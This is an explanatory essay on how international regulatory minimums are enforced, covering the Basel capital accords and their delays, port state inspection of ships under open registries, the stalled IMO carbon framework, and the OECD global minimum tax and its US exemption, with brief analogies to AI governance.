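The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank must also calculate its weighted assets with the committee's standard weights, and its final total must be at least 72.5% of that result. For a bank whose only assets are €100 million of company loans with a standard weight of 100%, the minimum capital is €100 million × 72.5% × 8% = €5.8 million. The bank that estimated defaults at 0.25% would need €5.8 million instead of €4.0 million. The floor limits the gain from optimistic estimates while still giving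 banks some reason to measure risk carefully.

### Other regulators check the rules

Since 2012 the committee has also reviewed how its members write the standards into law. A team drawn mostly from other members' regulators compares the national rules with the Basel text, discusses the differences with the authorities and publishes one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". A stricter rule in one area does not make up for a looser one elsewhere. The reviewers look mainly at the rules, so the grade does not show how firmly a supervisor applies them.

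Several members corrected their rules during their reviews, so the prospect of a bad grade did change behaviour. The European Union was harder to influence. In December 2014 the committee graded its rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One reason was that the EU let banks that used models for other loans give many government bonds a weight of zero. Another was its exemption for trades with ordinary companies in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. For these trades, banks did not have to hold capital against the chance that the customer's credit would weaken.

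The committee had no penalty to impose, and the EU kept the derivatives exemption. The EU's market was too large for other countries to shut out over a technical breach, and European companies valued the cheaper contracts. Peer review seems to work on governments that want to comply but have made mistakes, or that would find a bad grade embarrassing. It had much less effect on a large economy that had departed from the standard on purpose.

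### Does one rule make banks fail together?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that the uniformity of the accords was itself dangerous, because regulators know too little about financial risk to be confident of writing the right rule. If every country uses the same rule, a mistake in it pushes banks everywhere towards the same assets. Low risk weights for mortgages and highly rated mortgage securities, for example, rewarded banks in many countries for holding them, and those banks were in trouble together when house prices fell. Smuha's warning about common AI rules follows the same logic.

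One reply is that the accords set a minimum, so a country that distrusts the risk weights can add a stricter rule. The United States had its own leverage ratio long before Basel III. This answers only part of the objection, because a country is not allowed to try a rule that is looser in some respects and stricter in others, even if the combination would be safer. It is also hard to say how much of the damage in 2008 came from the common rule. Canada's banks came through the crisis without a failure while Ireland's collapsed, although both countries followed the Basel standards, so supervision, funding and the local housing market evidently mattered a great deal.

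The more serious difficulty is that bank failures cross borders. A country that experiments with a loose rule puts its neighbours' banks at risk too, and it can call any favour to its own banks an experiment. Romano's proposal tries to deal with this by letting a country depart from the standard only if other regulators review its reasons first and monitor the results afterwards. Regulators would then use peer review to approve differences as well as to find fault with them. The proposal would still depend on regulators being willing to withdraw permission from a powerful member, which the European case gives little reason to expect.

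The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, goes further and doubts that reducing competitive inequality this way is desirable. That view is easier to defend if depositors and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses when a lightly regulated bank fails.

### Waiting for the others

The committee's members agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and promised to apply it by January 2022. They later moved the deadline to 2023 because of the pandemic. As of December 2026, some of the largest members have still not finished applying it.

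American regulators proposed their version in 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by a double-digit percentage, and the banks fought it hard. In March 2026 the regulators replaced it with a package that would lower them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), the package would cut the largest banks' common equity requirement by 2.4%, or by 4.8% including changes to stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. With both changes, a bank that now needs $100 billion would need $95.2 billion. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The Fed has scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

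Even with these cuts, Fed staff told the board in March, the proposal would be stricter overall than the Basel text, though it departs from it in places. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than Basel would require, and that the gap is the largest ever recorded. A minimum standard lets a state give up such extra strictness, even if its rivals then feel pressure to do the same. Fed staff expected the cuts to make bank failures more likely, though only by an "immaterial amount".

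Bowman defended the changes mainly on domestic grounds, saying that existing requirements had limited lending and pushed business towards less regulated non-bank lenders. If she is right, this shift is larger than any the weights caused, since the Basel standards do not apply to those lenders at all.

Britain and the EU were more open about delaying rules because of other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the British rules by a year, to January 2027, and gave uncertainty about American plans as a reason. The EU began applying most of its version in January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor until 2030. But the European Commission postponed the rules on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027, because it did not want European banks to face them before their American and British competitors did.

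Each of these decisions was reasonable for a government that did not want to be the only strict one. A threshold like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment might have reassured these governments, but the Basel Committee set a calendar date instead, with no penalty for missing it. Once the United States was late, the other governments could infer very little from the date about when their competitors would implement the rules.

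## How did shipping conventions reach ships registered under lax flags?

A shipowner can escape a country's rules by registering the ship in another country, which takes little more than paperwork. Shipping conventions reached these ships because the countries they visit began enforcing the rules on every ship in port, whatever its flag. Port enforcement works where an inspector can see the breach and the ship needs to use the port. Tankers that avoid the inspecting ports mostly escape it, and it doesn't help when states can't agree on a rule, as with shipping's carbon emissions.

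### Why owners register ships abroad

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, can enforce rules on board. Many states register only ships with some real tie to the country, such as a local owner, but open registries accept ships from owners anywhere. Panama's was an early one, and in 1922 an American company moved the registration of two passenger liners there so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

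Later owners had more lasting reasons to use open registries. An open registry typically charges fees based on a ship's size and leaves its profits untaxed. The owner can hire seafarers from any country at whatever wage they will accept, and could once expect the flag state to make few checks on safety equipment such as lifeboats. The flag state earns fees from ships that may never visit. A private company based in Virginia runs Liberia's registry for the government. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity.

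Larkfield, the AI claims firm, would have to hire staff in a new country to benefit from looser rules, but a shipowner can change flags by filing a few forms and repainting the home port on the stern. One would therefore expect undercutting to be worse in shipping than almost anywhere else. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag but never defines one, and the phrase has done little to restrain open registries.

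### How a rule reaches a state that never accepted it

Four conventions matter most. SOLAS covers a ship's construction, fire protection and lifesaving equipment. MARPOL limits pollution by oil, chemicals, sewage, rubbish and exhaust gases. The STCW convention sets minimum training and rest for crews. The Maritime Labour Convention, which belongs to the International Labour Organization (ILO) and not to the IMO, covers seafarers' contracts, pay, living quarters and medical care. (The IMO has also been working on a code for autonomous ships.)

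Each convention took effect only after ratification by a minimum number of states with a minimum share of the world's merchant tonnage. MARPOL needed 15 states with at least half of the tonnage, and the Maritime Labour Convention needed 30 states with a third. These thresholds resemble those that Barrett and Dannenberg tested, but they count ships as well as countries because ratification by 50 states without fleets would change nothing at sea. But a few large registries can delay a convention. States agreed on a ballast water convention in 2004, but it didn't reach its threshold of 35% of tonnage until 2016. Panama, then the largest registry, joined a month later.

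Amending a convention used to be just as slow. Changes to an earlier version of SOLAS needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Most governments had no objection to them but never formally accepted them. The newer conventions therefore use tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent and leaves opponents to organise any objection. Once two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted a technical amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, object in writing.

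A treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. MARPOL therefore requires its parties to apply its rules to those states' ships too, so that the ships get "no more favourable treatment". The other three conventions have similar clauses. Parties can do this because a state controls its own ports and may set conditions for entering them, even for ships whose flag state never accepted the rules. A flag state outside the convention can still offer owners an exemption, but it is worth little to a ship that trades with ports where the rules apply, such as Rotterdam.

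The penalty also falls on a single ship, which makes it easier to impose. When the European Union departed from the Basel standards, the Basel Committee could only publish a bad grade. A port inspector, by contrast, can detain a dangerous ship without accusing its flag state of anything.

### A tanker arrives in Rotterdam

Port states had these powers for years before they used them systematically. In 1978 several western European governments were about to start checking living and working conditions on visiting ships. That March the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany after its steering gear failed. It spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil, and Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* lists poor monitoring of the ship's condition and inadequate crew training among the causes. After a public outcry, the governments widened their plan to cover safety and pollution.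 In 1982 they signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), an agreement between maritime authorities to inspect foreign ships by common rules. It now has 27 active members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia has been suspended since 2022.

Suppose the *Marisol*, an 18-year-old oil tanker under the flag of Vanuatu, is heading for Rotterdam. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2018) explains that Paris MoU members share a database that gives every ship risk points, and that a ship with five or more counts as high-risk. The *Marisol* has five: two for being a tanker, one for being over 12 years old and two because Vanuatu's ships have a poor record. Under Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after its last inspection anywhere in the region. The *Marisol* was last inspected seven months ago,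 so the Dutch authorities must inspect it.

The inspector starts with the certificates, most of which a private classification society has issued on Vanuatu's behalf. If the ship looks neglected, the inspector examines it further even when the certificates are valid. On the *Marisol*, the inspector finds a fire pump that doesn't work and a fire door that won't close, one of the most common defects in the region. The broken pump is serious enough to detain the ship until the owner repairs it. If the tanker earns $40,000 a day, five days in port cost the owner $200,000, far more than maintaining the pump would have. A third detention within three years would get the ship banned from every port in the region for at least three months.

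The owner could also have the ship inspected less often by choosing a better flag. Under Liberia's flag, the *Marisol* would have only three points and would be due for inspection after 10 to 12 months. The best ships under well-ranked flags are due after 24 to 36 months. A registry's bad record therefore causes delay and expense even for customers whose ships are sound.

### Ranking the flags

The Paris MoU publishes the ranking every year as a white, a grey and a black list. It measures each flag against a benchmark of no more than 7% of its ships detained, with a margin for chance. For a flag with 100 inspections, the benchmark is seven detentions and the margin is 4.7 either way, so two or fewer detentions put it on the white list and 12 or more put it on the black list. The table uses figures for 2023 to 2025 from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

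| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 48 | 14.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, although Panama is only 31 detentions below its limit. Only ten flags are on the black list, and most of them are small.

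In 2025, inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections and found defects in 60% of them. They detained 688 ships and banned 19. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 2.99% in 2019. The Paris MoU looked into the rise and found no particular kind of defect behind it, but warns that shipping standards may be slipping.

### What do inspections change?

Detentions show that inspectors find bad ships, but they don't show whether ships improve after being inspected. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 4,080 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001 and found that the number of defects was 63% lower at a ship's next inspection.

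Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. A ship inspected in an unusually bad month will tend to look better next time, whatever its owner does. The worst ships may also never return to Sweden to be inspected again. And fewer defects do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, 63% is a large effect for a visit that usually lasts a few hours, and it is hard to believe that owners were ignoring the inspectors.

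### Why tanker owners obeyed one oil rule and ignored another

Inspectors can only enforce what they can check. The tanker rules that Barrett cites as a case of tipping are an unusually clear test of how much this matters. An empty tanker needs ballast to stay stable. Older tankers pumped seawater into their cargo tanks after unloading, then pumped it out before the next cargo, along with any oil that had stuck to the tank walls.

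States first tried a performance rule, which sets a result the ship must achieve. From the 1950s they limited how oily the discharge could be near coasts, and they later capped the total for each voyage at one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, so a tanker that carried 150,000 tons could discharge 10 tons of oil. MARPOL added an equipment rule, which sets what the ship must have on board. The approved equipment included separate ballast tanks and crude oil washing, which sprays the cargo tanks with crude oil from the cargo so that less oil sticks to them. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

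*Regime Design Matters*, by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares how well owners complied with the two kinds of rule. In the 1970s, the oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the legal limit on average. Independent owners, who owned most of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit, which would mean 300 tons a voyage for the tanker above. By contrast, at the end of 1991, 94% of tankers built before 1980 and 98% of newer ones had the equipment MARPOL required.

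Cost can't explain this. Separate ballast tanks earn the owner nothing and take up room that could hold cargo, which is why most shipping states had opposed the equipment rule. Crews, however, could meet the discharge limits by letting the oily water settle and keeping the oil, which even saved a little of the cargo. A general change in attitudes to pollution can't explain it either, because Mitchell compared the same industry, under the same governments, over much the same years.

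The rule requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks was easier to enforce than the rule limiting oil discharges. A crew could break the discharge rule at night, hundreds of miles from land. If an aircraft saw the slick, someone had to link it to a particular ship and then pass the evidence to the flag state, which often did nothing or imposed a small fine. A port inspector can check for separate ballast tanks at any time in a ship's life. The equipment rule also rarely had to rely on punishment, because it worked mostly by making violations hard to commit. An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks needed a shipyard to build an illegal tanker, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and none of them had much to gain by helping.

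It also had the backing of the United States. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the US, which wanted stricter rules and had far more power to get them. In the 1970s the US government threatened to require the equipment on any tanker entering American ports if other states didn't agree to a common rule. Few owners of large tankers could afford to give up the American market.

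It would be a mistake to conclude that equipment rules always work better. Mitchell himself later cautioned, in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, that a comparison between treaties has to allow for differences in the problems they address. Ballast was a convenient problem, because once a ship has separate tanks, using them is the easiest thing to do. Other equipment is easier to get round. Ships must also carry a separator that removes oil from waste water in the engine room, and some crews have fitted a "magic pipe" that carries the waste past it into the sea. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in the United States over such dumping, which came to light because a newly hired engineer reported it. The separator was on board the whole time. (An inspector of AI systems might likewise find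 a stop button without learning whether anyone would dare to press it.)

### Did the open registries improve?

When port states punish bad ships, they also put pressure on the registries that attract them. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre describes a "race to the middle" between open registries and stricter maritime states. She found that new open registries usually began with low standards to attract owners. As other states penalized ships flying their flags, the larger registries ratified more conventions and took inspection more seriously. They didn't catch up with the strictest maritime states, some of which had meanwhile relaxed their own rules to keep their ships, often by opening a second, looser register.

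Pressure on these ships came from groups that could deny their owners something they wanted. Port states applied it on safety and pollution. On wages, most of the pressure came from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of trade unions whose dockworkers can refuse to unload a ship that lacks an acceptable pay agreement. In fishing, countries refused to buy the catch of vessels that broke conservation rules. Standards rose most where exclusion was a real threat, so a registry could have decent safety standards and still do little about pay.

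Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands fit this account well, although their good records may be partly due to their customers. Large owners with new ships prefer a respectable flag, and oil companies inspect tankers themselves before hiring them. The black list supports the argument that when an established registry becomes stricter, owners of the worst ships look for another, and some government is always willing to register them for the fees. Port inspections have made that business small and unattractive but have not ended it.

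### Ships that avoid the inspectors

Nine regional agreements now cover most of the world's ports, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system, but they aren't equally strict. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07% of ships inspected around the Black Sea, while the comparable rate in the Paris region is about 4.7%. A high rate can mean tough inspectors or bad ships, so these two rates alone are weak evidence about enforcement. A second paper by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (2009), provides better evidence from 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean. The place of inspection accounted for 17% of the explained variation in which ships were detained, after the ship's age (40%) and its classification society (31%). An owner whose ship might be detained therefore has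 some reason to choose its ports carefully.

Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil have no valid registration at all. Western governments have pressed registries to strike off ships that carry Russian or Iranian oil, and many registries have done so. Some of these tankers now sail under a false flag, which means they claim a registration that the state never gave or has withdrawn. Others hold papers from a registry that exists only as a website. No flag state is responsible for such ships, and their insurance may be worthless.

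Port inspections can do little about a tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in a country willing to accept it. Paris MoU warns that such ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, which puts them outside the inspection system. A coastal state can sometimes act anyway. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the *Kiwala*, a tanker sailing to a Russian port without a valid flag, and its inspectors found 40 defects. But boarding a tanker at sea is slow and can be dangerous, and although the law allows warships to board a ship without nationality, it is much less clear about what they may do next.

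### The dispute over a carbon price

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL that would make large ships cut the emissions from their fuel or pay for the excess. The vote was 63 to 16, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025). Under the draft, a ship would pay $100 per tonne for missing the stricter of two targets and $380 per tonne for any emissions above the looser one. The money would help poorer countries and reward cleaner fuels. Because the framework was an amendment, it would take effect by tacit acceptance in 2027 if two-thirds of the parties voting adopted it in October. Port inspectors would then enforce it even on ships whose flag states had opposed it.

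The US government set out to stop the Net-Zero Framework. In August, four cabinet secretaries rejected it in a joint statement, saying President Trump would accept no environmental agreement that unfairly burdened the United States (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Before the October meeting, the government threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs and port charges (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). Opponents also sought a procedure under which the amendment would bind only states that explicitly accepted it. According to the Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*, this method rarely succeeds.

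The vote on adoption never took place because Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*). S&P Global reported that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Greece and Cyprus, both major shipping nations, abstained. Even if the framework had been adopted, opponents might have blocked it afterwards through objections from states that register half the world's tonnage. Liberia, which opposed the framework, and Panama together register roughly a third, so opponents were within reach of that threshold.

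The committee could still agree on less divisive matters. At its meeting in April and May 2026 it adopted new limits on air pollution in the north-east Atlantic, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) records, and planned to return to the framework on 4 December. On that date it left the earlier session adjourned and settled for a three-page outline of a new text. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make the later work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that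 backed the measures.

The outline is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that one target would replace the framework's two, at least at first, and that its level is undecided. A company that missed the target could invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, instead of paying into a fund, as the framework would have required. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in spring 2027, and the committee could reopen the adjourned session on 15 October 2027 (The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*).

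In the simple game with a penalty for loose rules, only the states that had accepted the minimum imposed penalties. In this case, the largest opponent of a minimum threatened to penalise the states that wanted one. It used access to its ports as leverage, much as it had in the 1970s to get separate ballast tanks onto the world's tankers.

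## How does the global minimum tax work without every state joining?

Under the global minimum tax, if a state taxes a large company below the minimum rate, other states can collect the difference. That gives low-tax countries a reason to collect it themselves, and most of them now do, although no treaty obliges them to. This pressure did not work on the United States, which in January 2026 won an exemption for its companies from the rules that let other states collect, after Congress had come close to taxing investors from countries that used those rules.

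### Four decades of falling rates

The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts the average company tax rate worldwide at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025. Of 111 countries and territories in the OECD's figures, 94 had a lower rate in 2021 than in 2000 and only four had a higher one, according to Austaxpolicy's *OECD releases new corporate tax statistics*.

The decline in corporate tax rates stopped around the time of the agreement or slightly before it. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) gives an average of 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019, and 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. OECD (2024) suggested that governments may have stopped cutting partly because they expected a minimum. That is plausible, since they were already negotiating one, but the pandemic had also left them short of money.

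### What states agreed in 2021

The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) had the support of 137 countries and territories by November 2021. It set a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more. The minimum applies country by country, so a group can't offset a rate of 2% in one country against 28% in another.

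The statement calls the rules a "common approach", which each state may choose whether to adopt. But every state in the agreement must accept the rules when others apply them to its companies. The system depends heavily on this duty, because a government might otherwise treat a foreign top-up tax on its companies as a breach of its tax treaties.

The rules exempt pension funds and a group's operations in any country where it has less than €10 million of revenue and less than €1 million of profit. They also exempt income from international shipping, so countries with open registries can still leave shipowners' profits untaxed.

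### Who collects the missing tax?

Suppose a German group called Adlerberg makes a profit of €100 million on an island that taxes it at 5%, which is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum. A top-up tax covers the difference, but the rules exempt profit equal to 5% of the group's payroll on the island plus 5% of the value of its physical assets there. If Adlerberg has a payroll of €150 million and assets of €250 million on the island, €20 million of its profit is exempt. It owes a top-up of 10% on the remaining €80 million, which is €8 million, compared with €10 million if there were no exemption. With the €5 million it pays the island, its total tax is €13 million.

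This exclusion lets countries keep competing for factories and jobs. If Adlerberg's payroll and assets on the island totaled €2 billion, the exclusion would cover the whole €100 million and the group would owe no top-up. The tax falls mainly on profits with little activity behind them, such as the profits of a subsidiary that owns patents and employs a dozen people. The exclusion is more generous for the first ten years, starting at 10% of payroll and 8% of assets. At those percentages, Adlerberg would exclude €35 million and owe €6.5 million.

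The island has the first claim to the €8 million and can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany may charge the parent company under the "income inclusion rule". If Germany has no such rule, other countries where Adlerberg operates may collect the money from its subsidiaries there under the "undertaxed profits rule". Each country's share is proportional to the staff and physical assets Adlerberg has there.

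| Who has adopted the rules | Who collects the €8 million |
|---|---|
| The island, whatever others do | The island |
| Germany, but not the island | Germany |
| Only France and Japan | France and Japan, in shares |
| None of them | Nobody |

### Why the island stops undercutting

Once Germany has adopted the rules, Adlerberg pays €13 million whether or not the island acts. If the island keeps its tax at 5%, Germany collects €8 million of that and the island gains no advantage in attracting Adlerberg. If the island adopts a domestic top-up tax, its revenue from Adlerberg rises from €5 million to €13 million, and Adlerberg has no new reason to leave. The island can therefore gain from the minimum as soon as another country is ready to collect the top-up, whereas in Hebous and Keen's model a low-tax country gained only if high-tax countries raised their own rates in response.

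The island wouldn't want to raise its ordinary rate to 15%. That would cost Adlerberg €15 million, since the ordinary tax has no exclusion for payroll and assets, and it would also raise taxes on small local firms. A domestic top-up tax on large groups collects exactly the amount that another country would otherwise have collected.

Adlerberg might try to escape the German rule by moving its headquarters to a country without one. The backstop makes that pointless as long as the group does enough business in countries that apply it. It therefore does for tax roughly what port inspection does for shipping, since it reaches companies whose home state never accepted the standard. It also brings in revenue, whereas shutting a company out of a market costs the state that does it some trade. (Germany can collect tax that the island failed to charge, but it is less obvious how one country could supply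 human oversight that another had failed to require.)

### Did low-tax countries adopt it?

Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) reports that 46 countries and territories had a domestic top-up tax by January 2026, including most low-tax and no-tax jurisdictions. In July, Thomas, writing for Reuters, counted more than 60 that had adopted at least part of the rules.

The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, who told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the tax increase. Parkinson has an interest in playing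 down departures, but the figure fits the theory, since a company that left Guernsey would probably face the same tax elsewhere.

The global minimum tax was aimed at tax havens, but it has made them richer. Andrew Leahey, a tax scholar whom Speck also quotes, argues that a better test of the tax is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

### How much money has it raised?

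The OECD's *Addressing the tax challenges arising from the digitalisation of the economy* (2021) forecast that the global minimum tax would raise about $150 billion a year in extra revenue. The OECD had increased the forecast by January 2023, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*, but lowered it in *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024). According to Fortune (2023), the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, believed that loopholes had halved what a 15% minimum could raise, and that some of them had been added while the OECD worked out the details. In July 2026 the OECD published a figure for what the tax raised in 2024 and a forecast of what it should raise each year from now on. The forecast, which EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives in dollars, allows for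 the American exemption.

| Estimate | Extra revenue a year | Share of global company tax |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2021 | about $150bn | not given |
| OECD, January 2023 | about $220bn | 9% |
| EU Tax Observatory, October 2023 | $136bn ($270bn without loopholes) | under 5% (nearly 10%) |
| OECD, January 2024 | $155–192bn | 6.5–8.1% |
| OECD, July 2026, for 2024 only | $90–124bn | 2.4–3.4% |
| OECD, July 2026, future years | $91–155bn | 3.2–5.4% |

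Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute notes in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the 2024 result is about a third of the OECD's 2023 forecast. That is true when both are measured as a share of total company tax revenue, but in dollars the result is about half the forecast, because governments now collect more company tax in total. Michel blames old data and the assumption that nearly every country would adopt the rules. But 2024 was also only the first year, and several low-tax territories, including Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda, did not start charging the tax until 2025. The EU Tax Observatory's forecast has been more accurate than the OECD's.

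### Are companies shifting less profit?

The best early evidence on how companies responded comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper of July 2026. It compares groups with revenue just above €750 million, which the tax covers, with groups just below, which it doesn't. The two kinds of group are otherwise similar, so any divergence in their tax rates after 2023 is likely due to the new tax. Groups above the line paid 1 to 2 percentage points more of their profit in tax than they otherwise would have, and the paper found no clear fall in their investment or employment.

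Michel thinks it is too early to be reassured about investment. Applying other economists' estimates to a rise of 1.7 points, he expects investment to eventually fall by about 8%. The comparison is also limited because a group with €800 million of revenue may behave quite differently from Apple or Microsoft, and because the OECD used group-wide accounts, which don't show where each group booked its profits. The 2024 revenue figure comes from extending this result to other companies, so it is an estimate, not a count of tax receipts.

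Most evidence so far on how the tax affects profit shifting comes from models. OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%. It also expects effective tax rates to rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points in "investment hubs", which attract far more foreign investment than their economies would suggest, compared with 2.8 to 3.7 points on average. Differences between countries' effective rates would shrink by 19% to 25%. If that is right, at least three-quarters of the difference will remain, and companies will still have some reason to move profits.

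The EU's earlier rules against tax avoidance also suggest modest expectations for the minimum tax. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel find in *More Is Not Always Better* that these rules closed off particular ways of shifting profit but raised little revenue for the complexity they added.

### Competing with credits instead of rates

A country that can't offer a low rate can give companies money in other ways. Suppose the island now taxes Adlerberg's €100 million profit at 15% and wants to hand back €5 million for research. An ordinary tax credit would cut Adlerberg's tax to €10 million, an effective rate of 10%. Ignoring the exclusion for payroll and assets, the group would then owe a €5 million top-up, which would cancel the benefit.

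The original rules treated a refundable credit differently, counting it as income, like a grant. The government pays this kind of credit in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. Adlerberg's income becomes €105 million and its tax stays at €15 million, so its effective rate is 14.3%. It owes a top-up of only €750,000 and keeps €4.25 million of the €5 million credit.

The distinction between refundable and ordinary credits had some justification. A refundable credit costs a government cash, as a subsidy does, so the government may be more careful about granting one. But the distinction favoured countries that could afford to pay, and it put American companies at a disadvantage because the United States relies heavily on ordinary credits.

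In January 2026 states relaxed the treatment of ordinary credits as part of the deal that exempted American companies. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a group may add certain credits back to the tax it has paid when it calculates its effective rate. These credits must be generally available and depend on what a company spends or physically produces in the country. The usual limit is 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is greater. With its payroll of €150 million, Adlerberg could receive €8.25 million in ordinary credits without owing any top-up. It would pay €6.75 million on a profit of €100 million, a rate of 6.75%, which is less than half the minimum.

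*How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* (Dom, 2026), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the amendments a political compromise that partly sidesteps the 15% floor. It adds that developing countries could face renewed pressure to offer the kind of tax breaks that the minimum had given them a reason to refuse. Nobody has properly assessed how much tax competition the amendments will bring back.

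There is little sign so far of a subsidy race. The OECD's 2026 statistics show fairly stable tax support for research, with a slight increase in one type of incentive. But they cover only tax breaks for research, so they would not include a cash grant for a factory or a cheap electricity contract.

### How the United States won its exemption

The American government had been one of the minimum's main supporters. Biden (2021) welcomed it in *Statement by President Joe Biden on Today's Agreement of 130 Countries* as a way to "halt the race to the bottom". But Congress never adopted the rules, and on 20 January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

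This did not stop other countries from applying the rules to American companies. A temporary measure protected the profits these companies earned at home, but it was due to expire at the end of 2025. After that, if tax credits had cut an American company's rate at home to, say, 12%, France could have used the backstop to collect part of the difference. The US government considered this an attempt to tax beyond France's borders.

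Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, section 899, as part of Trump's main budget bill. It would have imposed extra tax on payments from the United States to people and companies connected with countries that had "unfair foreign taxes". A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* explains that these included the backstop. So a French investor could have paid more tax on American dividends because of a French rule aimed at American multinationals.

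On 26 June 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the G7, a group of large rich economies, was close to an understanding, and he asked Congress to drop section 899 (Hürriyet Daily News, *G7 agrees to exempt US multinationals from global minimum tax*). Two days later the G7 (2025) announced that American multinationals would be fully exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the backstop, on their domestic and foreign profits. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. Congress passed the budget in July without section 899.

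The G7 could not change the agreement alone. Many other countries worried that the concession would put their own companies at a disadvantage, and the talks took another six months. On 5 January 2026, all 147 countries and territories then in the agreement, including China and India, accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement.

Formally, any country can qualify for the exemption if it has a headline tax rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15% and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that its companies pay less than 15% on their combined foreign profits. In January only the United States was on the list of qualifying countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Others can apply in 2027 or 2028.

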